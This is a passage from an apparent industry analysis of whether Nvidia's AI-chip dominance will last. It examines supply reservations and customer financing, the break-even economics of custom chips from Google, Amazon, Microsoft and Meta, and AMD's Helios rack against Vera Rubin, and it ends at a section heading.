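Economists call it foreclosure when a firm uses its control over a bottleneck to keep rivals from an input they need. A buyer can have a similar effect by reserving the input first. If Nvidia contracts for most of the HBM that three companies can produce in 2027, AMD can't make more accelerators, however good its design is. In July 2025 Morgan Stanley estimated that Nvidia would take about 60 per cent of the CoWoS wafers available in 2026 and AMD 11 per cent.

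Nvidia does not seem to be hoarding. If revenue grows by 75 per cent in the next fiscal year, as the company forecasts, it will reach about $740 billion. At a gross margin of 71.5 per cent, the cost of goods would be about $211 billion, so the $390 billion would cover about 22 months of those costs. A company that expects to grow this fast, in an industry where a new factory takes years to build, could need that much without any wish to harm competitors, though they still go without the parts.

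The reservations also do not appear to have shut rivals out. DIGITIMES forecasts that shipments of custom chips will more than double in 2027, to 15.3 million, while Nvidia's rise by 18 per cent. Suppliers are selling Google and Amazon the memory and packaging for those chips. Unit counts overstate the custom chips' position a little, because a unit of Nvidia's Rubin uses more silicon and memory than many of them do, so Nvidia's share of the scarce inputs could hold up while its share of units falls. But DIGITIMES also reports that Nvidia is considering versions of Rubin Ultra with less memory, which would be odd if it had cornered the supply.

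The same contracts become a liability if demand falls. This has happened to Nvidia twice on a small scale. In August 2022, after sales of gaming chips dropped, it took a charge of about $1.3 billion for stock and purchase orders it no longer needed. In early 2025, the US government began to require a licence for exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge, which cut that quarter's gross margin by about ten percentage points. Nvidia's commitments are now many times larger. Colliander (2026), in *Nvidias dolda miljardrisk*, calculates that they have grown fortyfold in three years and notes that Nvidia's auditor had identified them as the hardest judgement in its audit.

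Writing off a tenth of $390 billion would cost $39 billion, about half of Nvidia's operating income in the October quarter. Nvidia could absorb that today, but a write-off would probably come in a slump, when its income would be much lower. If memory prices fell and the contracts fix prices as well as quantities, Nvidia would also keep paying 2026 prices while AMD and Google bought memory at lower prices. Nearly all the supply commitments in the July schedule fall due by January 2029, soon after the new memory factories should be running.

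### How much of the margin scarcity could explain

When vendors can sell everything they make, market share depends on how many parts each one has. If Nvidia has parts for 80 systems, AMD has parts for 20, and buyers want 150, their shares will be 80% and 20% whether Nvidia's systems are twice as good as AMD's or slightly worse. Quality still affects the price each can charge, so margins provide some evidence of quality that shares don't.

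If supply were plentiful, Nvidia would need a fourfold lead to earn a 75 per cent gross margin against a rival with the same production costs that sold at cost. A twofold lead would be enough if the rival needed a 50 per cent margin to pay for its own designs.

The benchmark results suggest that Nvidia has a lead of that size on some work and none on the rest. In SemiAnalysis's Kimi K2.5 results, AMD could halve its price at the cheapest operating point and still lose, so the product alone can justify Nvidia's margin there. At the most expensive point, AMD was already cheaper. Buyers with that kind of work who still chose Nvidia must have had another reason, such as software, habit or a shortage of AMD chips. If AMD could supply them all, Nvidia would have to cut its prices for them or lose some of them.

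Nvidia may also be about to test how much buyers will pay. Shilov reports that rising costs have led it to revise its pricing strategy for the next fiscal year. If revenue grew 75 per cent on 18 per cent more chips, revenue per chip would rise by about half, though some of the increase would come from networking and from racks that contain more. If buyers pay more while every vendor is short of parts, it will be hard to tell whether they do so because the product is better or because they cannot buy elsewhere.

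### Whether suppliers follow the roadmap

Nvidia's access to supply could itself result from the first two premises. A memory maker that builds a production line for a new kind of HBM needs a customer that will still be buying its output years later. Nvidia's published roadmap and delivery record can reassure suppliers as they do buyers, and the company sells more of each generation than of the last. On this view, suppliers reserve capacity for Nvidia because its products sell, so supply is not a separate explanation.

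Nvidia can also afford to pay more than its rivals for each scarce part. If two vendors need the same packaging slot, and one makes $30,000 of gross profit on the finished chip and the other $10,000, the first can outbid the second by up to $20,000. A better chip therefore attracts supply even if the supplier doesn't consider the vendor's roadmap.

This is probably a fair account of how Nvidia came to hold so much capacity. But suppliers will also commit to a customer with no record of selling chips. Matsuoka cites reports that attribute up to 40 per cent of the world's ordinary memory output to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. OpenAI had no accelerator business when it made those arrangements, but it planned to spend a great deal of money, and so do Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

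The reply is not enough to defend premise 4 either. Suppose Nvidia gets its parts because its products are good, and gets customers because it has the parts. Once anyone can buy the parts, having them no longer attracts customers, and Nvidia has to win those customers on the quality of its products. The benchmarks suggest that it would win many of them but not all.

### Financing the buyers

The other explanation is that Nvidia helps finance its customers. It invests in companies that buy its chips, guarantees their rent and gives some customers longer to pay. In the year to January 2026 it put $17.5 billion into private companies and infrastructure funds, including AI developers that purchase its products, and in early October it completed a $30 billion investment in OpenAI. Its portfolio includes 13 listed and 229 private companies, according to 卜, in *AI需求仍在狂飙*. Tunguz (2026), a venture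 investor, counts $101 billion of equity in the start-ups and smaller cloud firms that buy its chips, and argues that Nvidia is funding the buyers who fill the gap left by slower growth at the hyperscalers.

Critics call this demand circular. If Nvidia invests $100 in a start-up that spends all of it on Nvidia's systems, the cash comes back as revenue. Nvidia has spent about $25 making the goods and owns a stake for which it nominally paid $100. If the start-up would otherwise have bought nothing, Nvidia gains as long as the stake is worth more than $25. A rival with a gross margin of 50 per cent would need its stake to be worth more than $50. High margins therefore make it cheaper to finance customers, which is an advantage over AMD (AMD has instead given some large customers warrants to buy its own shares). Financing can also hide a price cut. A customer that receives $20 of support with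 a $100 order has in effect paid $80, but Nvidia's reported margin does not change.

Nvidia's guarantees are larger than its investments. At the Ohio campus that OpenAI will lease, Nvidia has agreed to support up to $105 billion of site costs, in phases that begin in fiscal 2029, and its exposure shrinks as OpenAI pays rent. Nvidia estimates that each generation of hardware there could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. At a 72 per cent gross margin, even the lower figure would yield $108 billion of gross profit, slightly more than the maximum guarantee. The guarantee looks like a good bargain if OpenAI stays solvent long enough to fill the site once.

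Kress answered the criticism on the August earnings call, saying the returns would be excellent and "our risk is limited" (Fortune, 2026). She expected AI developers to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the next year, and said other customers could use the hardware if one partner's plans changed. For the smaller cloud firms, Nvidia satisfies the banks by promising to pay for a minimum share of a data centre's capacity, and takes a cut of rental income above that level.

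Some of the charge is overstated. The $17.5 billion was about 8 per cent of that year's revenue, and hyperscalers, which mostly spend their own profits, provide over half of sales. The longer payment terms are also weak evidence. Nvidia's customers took an average of 60 days to pay in the July quarter, up from 45, which amounts to roughly $16 billion of extra credit. Nvidia attributes this to large agreements with certain investment-grade customers. Those buyers need credit least, so the longer terms look more like a concession to their bargaining power than financial help.

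Kress's point about reusing the hardware is less convincing, because OpenAI is most likely to default when demand for AI computing is weak generally, and that is when other tenants would be hardest to find. According to Hudson Labs' summary of Nvidia's July-quarter filing, Nvidia might then have to take over long leases and buy capacity that its cloud partners had failed to sell. It would have to pay for these at the same time as its memory contracts. In the late 1990s, Lucent and Nortel lent young telephone companies the money to buy their equipment, and after 2000 customer failures and falling orders hit both lenders together. Matsuoka treats circular financing as one way a crash could spread, and gives a crash in AI computing a 25 per cent probability.

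The hyperscalers' orders also depend partly on the AI developers. Anthropic has contracted to buy more than $180 billion of Nvidia-based computing through cloud companies, with deliveries running to 2028. If Anthropic couldn't pay, the cloud companies would want fewer chips. According to 卜, SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to earn $450 billion before interest, tax and depreciation in the year to January 2028, and thinks Nvidia's obligations could pass $1 trillion. It leaves open whether Nvidia could meet them all in a downturn.

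### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Evidence from a period when any vendor could get packaging and memory promptly would distinguish these explanations better than the evidence available now. Delivery times would show when that period began, because a buyer who can get any maker's system within a few weeks is choosing on merit, price or switching cost.

| Once parts are easy to buy | If scarce supply explains Nvidia's success | If its products and switching costs do |
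|---|---|---|
| Price per unit of work | Nvidia's falls towards its rivals' | Nvidia keeps charging more for comparable work |
| Share of new orders | Rivals gain as soon as they can deliver | Buyers who settled for rivals return to Nvidia |
| Financing | Nvidia has to offer more of it per dollar of sales | Nvidia can withdraw it without losing orders |

The last row matters because Nvidia could hold its share and its reported margin by lending more.

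The test may come around 2028, when new memory factories should be producing, most of the supply contracts will be close to expiring, and customers will have to rewrite low-level code for Feynman anyway. If Matsuoka's longer shortage happens instead, there may be no clean test before 2030. Nvidia's inventory rose from $25.8 billion to $31.6 billion in the July quarter, which the company attributed to preparing for Rubin. A similar rise without a launch to explain it would be an early sign that supply had caught up with demand.

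## Large buyers that design their own chips

The buyers with the most to gain from leaving Nvidia can design their own accelerators instead of switching to another vendor, pay a manufacturer to make them, and keep the profit that Nvidia would have earned. This is the strongest objection to a durable moat, because these customers provide about half of Nvidia's revenue.

### From a design team to a finished chip

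To design a custom chip, the buyer's own architects first study the models they expect to run in two or three years. They decide how many arithmetic units and how much memory the chip needs, and how it will connect to neighbouring chips. They then describe what the circuits should do, but not where each one sits on the silicon.

Most buyers don't employ enough engineers to finish a chip design themselves, so a design partner, usually Broadcom or Marvell, turns the buyer's description of the chip into a layout of transistors and wires. The partner also adds circuits it has already developed, such as very fast data links. TSMC makes trial chips from the layout, and engineers test them for months. Fixing a serious fault requires new masks and delays the chip further.

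According to Epoch AI, Google designs the overall architecture of its TPU, while Broadcom does the physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and sells them to Google. Amazon does more of the work itself at Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip designer it bought in 2015. Its outside partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less from Amazon's chips than Broadcom does from Google's.

Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) puts Broadcom and Marvell at about 95 per cent of the market for custom AI chip design. A buyer that leaves Nvidia is therefore likely to depend on one of these two firms, and it will almost certainly still depend on TSMC. Google worked with the Taiwanese firm MediaTek as well as Broadcom on its seventh-generation TPU, which somewhat reduces its dependence on any one design firm.

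### When making beats buying

Suppose a buyer pays a fixed cost F to design a chip and C for each one it receives. The merchant's chip costs P, and the custom chip does a fraction u of the merchant chip's useful work. Replacing one merchant chip takes 1/u custom chips and costs C/u, so the design pays for itself once the buyer has replaced

N = F / (P − C/u)

merchant chips. The table starts from a fixed cost of $1 billion, a merchant price of $35,000 and a custom cost of $20,000. The fixed cost allows for software and some mistakes.

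| Case | Cost of replacing one merchant chip | Saving | Merchant chips replaced at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom chip does the same work | $20,000 | $15,000 | 67,000 |
| Custom chip does 80% of the work | $25,000 | $10,000 | 100,000 |
| 80%, and the merchant cuts its price to $30,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 | 200,000 |
| 80%, but six months late | $30,600 | $4,400 | 228,000 |

The last row assumes that the merchant offers 1.5 times as much work for the same price each year, so a late in-house chip competes with a better product.

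These quantities are small for a hyperscaler. One that spends $48 billion a year with Nvidia could buy about 1.4 million chips at $35,000 each, so even the quantity in the last row equals about two months of its orders. A company with $80 million to spend could buy about 2,300 chips and has no reason to consider designing its own.

This calculation leaves out running costs. A buyer whose chip does 80 per cent as much work as the vendor's needs 25 per cent more chips for the same output, and has to power and house them all.

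Nvidia can respond with a discount, but it has to offer a larger one once the buyer has paid for its own design. Suppose a buyer wants 500,000 Nvidia chips and expects each of its own chips to do 80 per cent of the work of one of Nvidia's. The design would cost $1 billion, or $2,000 for each Nvidia chip replaced. Before the buyer spends that money, Nvidia can keep the order by cutting its price to $27,000. Afterwards, Nvidia has to go below $25,000.

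### What accelerators cost to make and to buy

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates the cost of each part of the main Blackwell chip. High-bandwidth memory costs about $2,900 and advanced packaging $1,100, while the processor dies account for less than 15 per cent of the total. At Nvidia's prices, this implies a gross margin of about 80 per cent on the chip. The estimate leaves out research, software and networking, and Epoch AI thinks Nvidia earns a lower margin on the boards and trays it usually sells.

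The next table compares Blackwell with the two custom chips that have the largest known volumes. The last column shows price divided by peak 8-bit speed.

| Chip | Cost to make | Price to the buyer | Price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | $6,400 | $33,000–42,000 | About $15,000 |
| Google TPU, seventh generation | $4,600–5,500 | About $12,000 | About $5,200 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | No estimate | About $4,000 | About $6,000 |

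The Trainium2 price is SemiAnalysis's estimate of what each chip costs Amazon. The B200 price is for a chip in a rack-scale system, and Epoch AI excluded networking from it as far as it could.

Huang has replied to this kind of comparison that custom-chip partners also take margins of about 65 per cent, which is roughly right. Epoch AI puts Broadcom's margin on TPUs at about 60 per cent, with a plausible range of 50 to 65. But margins that look close can mean very different prices. For chips that cost the same to make, a seller with a 60 per cent margin charges 2.5 times that cost, one with 75 per cent charges four times, and one with 80 per cent charges five times, twice as much as the first.

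Matsuoka is much less optimistic about custom chips, and limits their advantage over newly bought merchant hardware to about 25 to 30 per cent. This estimate is for a newcomer that builds a Rubin-class chip and a data centre to house it, and pays $42,000 to $50,000 per accelerator, compared with $58,000 to $78,000 from a merchant. A custom design removes the merchant's margin but not the high price of memory, which all buyers get from the same three suppliers. Early custom chips also use only 45 to 55 per cent of their memory speed, against about 60 per cent for Nvidia's, so an ordinary effort costs about as much as buying from Nvidia. Matsuoka gives the newcomer a 25 per cent chance of success and a 41 per cent chance of loss, but these figures are judgements, not model results.

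The memory explanation doesn't fit Nvidia's accounts very well. If Nvidia sells Rubin for $58,000 to $78,000 and expects a gross margin of about 71.5 per cent, each chip costs it $17,000 to $22,000 to make, including memory. A partner that built the same chip at the same cost and earned a 60 per cent gross margin would charge $41,000 to $56,000. That is close to Matsuoka's range and would save the buyer 29 per cent. On this reading, the partner's margin is mostly what limits the saving, and a buyer that does more of the design itself, as Amazon does, can save more.

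Matsuoka's newcomer is also a poor model of a hyperscaler because it has no guaranteed work for its chips and little bargaining power with memory makers. Matsuoka attributes the success of the hyperscalers' own chips to captive demand.

For Google the saving looks larger. Tom's Hardware gives its seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, a peak of 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with about 5,000 for Blackwell. SemiAnalysis estimates that TPUs sustain about 90 per cent of their peak on the usual kind of AI model, and GPUs 70 to 80 per cent. If so, u is slightly above 1, at about a third of the price. Google says its total cost of owning an Ironwood chip is about 44 per cent below that of a Blackwell system. This saving is smaller than on the chip alone because power, cooling and buildings cost money whoever designed the processor. The 44 per cent figure is Google's own claim, but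 it is well above Matsuoka's limit.

### Google's eighth generation

Google has designed TPUs for more than a decade. It trains and runs its Gemini models on them and rents them to cloud customers.

In *Our eighth generation TPUs*, Amin Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, introduced two chips, one for training and one for serving. He wrote that Google had foreseen rising demand for inference several years earlier and decided that the two tasks needed separate designs. Both chips can run either kind of work.

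Google joins 9,600 of its TPU 8t training chips into a pod, a group of chips on one very fast network, with two petabytes of shared memory. The pod is rated at 121 exaflops (121 billion billion operations a second), nearly three times the speed of an Ironwood pod. It has only about 4 per cent more chips, so almost all of the gain comes from faster chips. Google says a further network can link up to a million chips for one job.

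In a group that large, some part is always failing. Google aims to keep the machine doing useful training more than 97 per cent of the time, and uses switches that redirect light between fibres to route around failed parts without stopping the job.

Google's TPU 8i is for inference. Each chip has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and 384 megabytes of much faster on-chip memory, three times as much on-chip memory as before. Google chose the on-chip size to fit the KV cache of a reasoning model. A pod has 36 groups of eight boards with four chips each, or 1,152 chips, and the new wiring more than halves the maximum number of steps a message needs to cross it.

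The wiring of a TPU pod matters because messages may have to pass through several chips, which makes them slower than messages inside Nvidia's smaller rack. Google claims that 8i delivers 80 per cent better inference performance per dollar than Ironwood, its own older chip, but this doesn't show whether 8i is cheaper to run than Nvidia's Rubin.

### TPUs for sale

Until 2026, outside customers could use TPUs only by renting them in Google's data centres. In April, Google's parent, Alphabet, said it would start selling TPUs to select customers and expected most of the revenue from these sales in 2027, according to MarketBeat's (2026) summary of its earnings call.

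By October, sales of TPU systems had become "a meaningful contributor" to growth, according to Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Google now installs TPUs in customers' own buildings and offers them through Oracle and the infrastructure company Crux AI. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives Google Cloud's quarterly revenue as $30.71 billion and its operating income as $11.12 billion, a margin of 36 per cent. Kurian didn't give a figure for TPU sales and said the ordinary cloud platform still brought in the vast majority of revenue.

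*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3, slower than 11% over nine months* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's filing for the quarter lists a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI. Google owns a minority stake in Crux AI, so part of this demand comes from a company it helps to fund. The filing also lists $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar promises covering other companies' data centres and power equipment, nearly as much as Nvidia's $108.5 billion. Those sites may not all hold TPUs, but the doubt about Nvidia's sales to customers it finances also applies to Google's sales.

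Anthropic is by far the most important outside customer for TPUs. In October 2025 it committed to use up to a million of them. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the filing lists about $800 billion of contracts for TPUs and GPUs. If that total includes the $180 billion of Nvidia-based computing Anthropic has ordered, Nvidia's share is a little over a fifth.

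Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease Broadcom's chips. ServerNews' *Broadcom одолжит Anthropic до $42 млрд, чтобы та получила чипы Broadcom* (2026) describes a partnership that covers computing capacity, leased equipment and finance, whereas Amazon and Microsoft mostly provide cloud services and distribution. Dina's *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (2026) cites a warning in Anthropic's filing that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest. The loan takes Broadcom well beyond designing chips for Google and exposes it to some of the same risk as Nvidia if AI developers run short of cash.

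IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* quotes an August estimate by Morgan Stanley that Google will sell 3.2 gigawatts of TPU systems in 2027 for about $84 billion. That would be roughly a ninth of the $740 billion or so that Nvidia's own growth forecast implies for nearly the same period.

Morgan Stanley assumes that Google earns a gross margin of 30 per cent on these sales. Broadcom takes about 60 per cent of what Google pays for the chip, so about $28 of each $100 that a customer spends on the chip pays for making it. The combined margin is 72 per cent, the same as Nvidia expects next quarter. It will be lower on a whole system, since Broadcom doesn't supply every part. But TPU customers still pay a large mark-up, so any saving over Nvidia has to come mainly from a chip that costs less to make for the work it does.

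### Amazon's Trainium

Amazon has the second-largest programme. It said in February 2026 that it had "landed" 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. Outside counts of custom chips are uncertain. Epoch AI had estimated 2.5 million a month earlier, partly from satellite images of data centres, and cut its figure after Amazon's announcement.

Even the lower number is well past break-even. About 1.5 Trainium2 chips match the peak speed of one H100 and cost $6,000 in total, against about $15,000 for the same peak speed from Blackwell. At that saving, Amazon would recover $1 billion of fixed cost after about 167,000 chips, and it has more than eight times that many. The calculation uses peak speed to measure useful work, so it probably overstates Trainium2's advantage, but there is plenty of room for error.

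The programme depends heavily on one customer. At the end of 2025, about a million of the chips were running for Anthropic at two sites, and Epoch AI's rough guess is that Anthropic uses 60 to 90 per cent of all Trainium2 capacity. Amazon has been trying to broaden its customer base. Tom's Hardware reports an agreement to supply OpenAI with two gigawatts of Trainium computing, and クラウド Watch's *GoogleとAWSがカスタムAIチップの提供を拡大 NVIDIA一強は崩れるか* (2026), a Japanese column from November, describes both Amazon and Google expanding the supply of their chips.

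Trainium3 became generally available in December 2025. It has about twice the computing speed of its predecessor, and Amazon connects 144 of the chips into one machine. Amazon has announced Trainium4 for late 2026 or early 2027, with three times the 8-bit speed of Trainium3.

### Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and a cancellation

Microsoft and Meta make far fewer chips than Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI, which leaves the Microsoft and Meta chip programmes out of its count of the world's computing capacity.

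Microsoft had the hardest start. Tom's Hardware reports that engineers designed its first chip, Maia 100, more for processing images than for generative AI, and that it never ran Microsoft's AI services at scale. Its successor, Maia 200, arrived about six months late, after OpenAI asked for design changes that made the chip unstable in simulations and members of the design team left. Since January 2026 Microsoft has used Maia 200 to serve OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models and its own Copilot assistant. The company claims 30 per cent better performance per dollar than the best hardware it already had. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, says it will keep buying from Nvidia and AMD.

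Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips for inference on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 it announced four more generations for deployment by the end of 2027, roughly one every six months, a faster schedule than Nvidia's. Meta says MTIA is not a replacement for GPUs. A month before the announcement, it agreed to buy millions of Nvidia chips, and it was also in talks to use Google's TPUs. Meta uses its own chips for steady inference work and Nvidia's for training its leading models.

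OpenAI signed an agreement with Broadcom in October 2025 for 10 gigawatts of custom accelerators and planned the first deployment for the second half of 2026. That is three times the capacity Morgan Stanley expects Google to sell to outside customers in 2027. The size of the agreement is weak evidence of the chip's quality, and a company's first design is the one most likely to fall behind schedule. OpenAI has also made commitments to Nvidia and AMD, so it is not relying on the Broadcom chip alone.

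Tesla's attempt to build its own training computer failed. It spent years on Dojo, which was built around an unusual 354-core processor, and disbanded the team in August 2025. The lead architect left, and about 20 engineers left to found a start-up. Tesla now relies on Nvidia for training and designs inference chips, which Samsung will make under a $16.5 billion contract. Tesla had too few chips to spread the fixed cost of developing Dojo over, which is the risk identified in the break-even calculation.

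### A target that moves every year

Nvidia's defenders argue that a custom chip takes years to design and is out of date when it arrives. If a custom chip costs the buyer $20,000 and a merchant chip costs $35,000, the custom chip must do at least 57 per cent of the merchant chip's work to match it on cost per unit of work. A custom chip that would have done 80 per cent on time falls to that threshold if it is about ten months late and the merchant's performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year. If the merchant's performance per dollar doubles each year, a delay of about six months has the same effect.

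Microsoft's Maia 200 matches Blackwell's 10 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic, but Microsoft deployed it a year after Blackwell reached customers in volume, in the same month that Nvidia launched Rubin. Maia 200 draws 750 watts, about three-quarters of what a Blackwell chip uses, which helps where power is short.

Google could be much later and still save money. At $12,000 a chip, it breaks even if its chip does 34 per cent of the merchant chip's work, so a chip that would have done 80 per cent on time could be two years late before the saving disappeared. Google is nowhere near that late. It offered new TPUs in August and December 2023, October 2024 and November 2025, and two more in 2026. Its transitions are also quick, since Broadcom tends to switch production from one generation to the next with little overlap, while Nvidia sells old and new chips together for several quarters. Annual releases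 therefore protect Nvidia from a newcomer's first attempt, but hardly at all from a company that has released chips at the same pace for years.

The claim that custom chips suit only fixed workloads has better support, and Maia 100 is the obvious example. A team that designs for the wrong workload finds out two or three years later. But the biggest operators have many workloads that change slowly. Deloitte projected that inference would take up two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, and a hyperscaler can run its steadiest inference on its own chips and buy GPUs for the rest. Google has less need to guess which workloads to design for, because it also develops the models. Its chips are useful beyond Gemini too, since Anthropic and the trading firm Citadel Securities use them.

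Most in-house chip programmes are small. Tom's Hardware puts Broadcom's share of TSMC's advanced packaging wafers for 2026 at about 15 per cent, a quarter of Nvidia's, although Broadcom serves Google, Meta and several others. Even a small programme can help a buyer bargain with Nvidia.

### Google as a rival that also practises co-design

"We are selling much more than just a chip," Kurian told investors in October. He described a TPU system as an integrated whole made up of hardware, system software, compilers and optical networking. Much the same description would fit Nvidia's racks.

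Google's version of co-design arguably goes further, since Google DeepMind helped design the chips that will run its own models. Vahdat traces several specifications to those models. The bandwidth of the training network, for example, comes from how engineers divide a trillion-parameter model among thousands of chips. Nvidia works closely with many AI developers, but it can't tune its hardware to one of them without making it less suitable for another.

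Google is evidence for premise 2, but it also practises co-design, so the practice alone can't set Nvidia apart from it. Nvidia's remaining advantage over Google must come from doing co-design better, from software and customer habit, or from supply.

Google has handicaps as a chip seller that Nvidia doesn't share. It competes with many of the companies that might buy TPUs, including Anthropic. According to Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a record of Alphabet's July earnings call, management gives Google's work on frontier models priority for TPU supply. An AI developer that depends on TPUs therefore has a supplier that may need the same chips to compete with it. Google also designed the TPU system around its own needs, so outside customers may not get all the gains from designing the chip and the model together.

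These handicaps will probably keep Google from replacing Nvidia as the general supplier, but Google could still reduce Nvidia's margin. Google needs TPUs for its own use anyway, and selling them to outside customers helps spread the design cost. If supply loosens, Google could give up much of its 30 per cent margin on outside sales and still be better off than if it sold none. Nvidia has no other business of comparable size, so any price cuts it made in response would noticeably reduce its total profit.

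## Other vendors that sell AI chips

Most buyers can't design an accelerator, so their alternative to Nvidia is either Google's TPUs or another merchant vendor. Outside China, AMD is the only merchant vendor besides Nvidia that sells a general-purpose accelerator, sells a rack-scale system, and promises a new generation every year. AMD is therefore the best test of whether a rival merchant can match Nvidia on premises 1 and 2 at once.

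### AMD's releases

| AMD product | Launched | Nvidia product of the same class, in volume | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI300X | December 2023 | H100, quarter to October 2022 | About 15 months |
| MI325X | October 2024 | H200, second quarter of 2024 | About 5 months |
| MI355X | June 2025 | Blackwell, quarter to January 2025 | About 6 months |
| MI455X | July 2026 | Rubin, quarter to October 2026 | Roughly level |

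The real lags are longer because AMD's dates are for launches, and volume sales can start months later. Even so, the gap has narrowed a good deal since 2023. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), the press release for its July launch, lists the MI500 series for 2027 and the MI600 series for 2028. If that schedule holds, AMD will release a new generation in a year when Nvidia plans only an upgrade.

Sources disagree about whether the MI455X was on time. SemiAnalysis reported early in 2026 that it might be late, and AMD replied that its systems were on target for the second half of the year (Tom's Hardware, *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*). In November, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said that the chip had shipped in volume in the September quarter and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first racks running (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC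 Demand*). Both accounts may be right, since AMD delivered the first racks when it said it would, but most of the planned capacity, roughly 3 gigawatts, is due in 2027.

AMD has kept up this pace on a much smaller budget than Nvidia's. Blackwood's (2026) *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y* implies operating expenses of about $4.4 billion for the September quarter, a little under half of Nvidia's $9.2 billion. That is 33 per cent of AMD's revenue, compared with 8 per cent for Nvidia, but AMD still made an operating profit of $2.8 billion. Its processors for PCs and servers help to pay for the accelerators. The fixed cost of annual releases is a heavier burden for AMD than for Nvidia, but AMD can evidently afford it.

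### Helios and Vera Rubin

AMD's earlier accelerators came in eight-GPU servers. Helios, its first rack-scale system, joins 72 MI455X GPUs and 18 server processors. At the launch, AMD (2026) claimed that Helios had 15 per cent more computing speed, 50 per cent more HBM and 50 per cent more bandwidth to other racks than the Vera Rubin NVL72. The links between GPUs within a rack are equally fast in both systems.

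AMD's computing claim depends on which Nvidia figure is used. A Helios rack peaks at 2.9 exaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, or 40.3 petaflops per GPU. AMD compares this with Rubin's 35 petaflops per GPU on dense arithmetic, which gives Helios a 15 per cent lead. TechRadar's *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute* notes that Nvidia publishes a higher figure than AMD for its rack, 3.6 exaflops. Nvidia's total uses Rubin's 50-petaflop peak with compressed data, so the fair comparison depends on the data. TechRadar also reports that AMD put its measured 4-bit speed at about half the peak, so a 15 per cent difference in peak speed is a poor guide to performance on real work.

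The claim about memory is well supported. Each MI455X has 12 stacks of HBM where Rubin has eight, which leaves more room for large models and for the records of users' conversations. But it reads that memory only 6 per cent faster than Rubin does, and reading speed usually limits how quickly a system answers. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) write in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that AMD's advantage would have been larger if Nvidia had not responded. Before AMD had sold any racks, Nvidia asked its suppliers to make Rubin's memory run well above the industry standard. The suppliers had to rework their designs, which held up Rubin's output for a time.

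The bandwidth claim appears to depend on an optional third network card per GPU. Shan and colleagues describe two cards that together match Rubin's speed, and the third would provide the extra 50 per cent.

AMD's boldest claim is that Helios delivers up to 30 per cent more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's Vera Rubin. AMD modelled Helios's performance, took Nvidia's from published specifications, and projected rental prices itself. Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet* (2026) notes that important networking figures also came from AMD simulations. Burke (2026), in *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72*, calls Helios the first AMD generation to start level with Nvidia's flagship on specifications. That is a fair reading of figures like these, but they don't establish that Helios matches Vera Rubin in use.

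Most independent measurements so far cover AMD's previous generation, and the results vary widely with the task. A report by Zuhair on the hardware site Wccftech put Nvidia's Blackwell rack up to 28 times ahead of the MI355X on mixture-of-experts models. InferenceX's later cost figures for Kimi K2.5 showed Nvidia as cheaper at one operating point and AMD as cheaper at another. AMD does better in small servers. Martin cites AMD's account of MLPerf results in which its MI350P card beat Nvidia's B300 by 18 per cent at generating video in bulk.

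### Where AMD's system falls short

Shan and colleagues are impressed by AMD's silicon but worried about its rack. The MI455X uses a finer manufacturing process than any competing accelerator and far more silicon than Rubin, yet it is only about 14 per cent faster in 8-bit arithmetic. They attribute this to a less efficient GPU design, which AMD makes up for with more material. Each MI455X also uses 50 per cent more HBM than a Rubin, so while memory is scarce and expensive, AMD can make fewer chips from the same allocation, and each costs more.

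AMD's Helios rack has been called "partial codesign" because AMD has no scale-up switch of its own and buys Broadcom's. Helios leaves about a sixth of each switch's links unused, since Broadcom didn't design the switch for a 72-GPU rack. The signal from AMD's chips is also too weak for the copper links, so a rack can need more than 550 extra chips to regenerate it. These chips increase the rack's cost and power use, and engineers have to tune them during setup. AMD argues that open standards let customers choose their parts, and Meta is building its own variant of Helios. But Broadcom is the only merchant supplier of a switch this fast, so for now AMD's customers depend on both AMD and Broadcom instead of on Nvidia.

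Helios also copies the internal cabling that slowed production of Nvidia's Blackwell. Nvidia removed those cables in Rubin, but announced the change too late for AMD to follow. Shan and colleagues therefore expected Helios production to start slowly. They also report that AMD's own engineers have less than a tenth as many GPUs for software development as Nvidia's, which matters more now that AI agents write and test much of that code. AMD could close this gap by spending more, but it would have to hold back chips that customers want to buy.

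The first SemiAnalysis article on AMD's software gave the company no chance of closing the gap with Nvidia. By July 2026, Shan and colleagues thought it had a great chance, provided it solved the problems with the rack and the development clusters. Helios seems to weaken Premise 2, since a rival merchant vendor has built a comparable system about 18 months after Nvidia's first 72-GPU rack reached customers in volume. But Nvidia may still be a year ahead in production.

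### AMD's revenue beside Nvidia's

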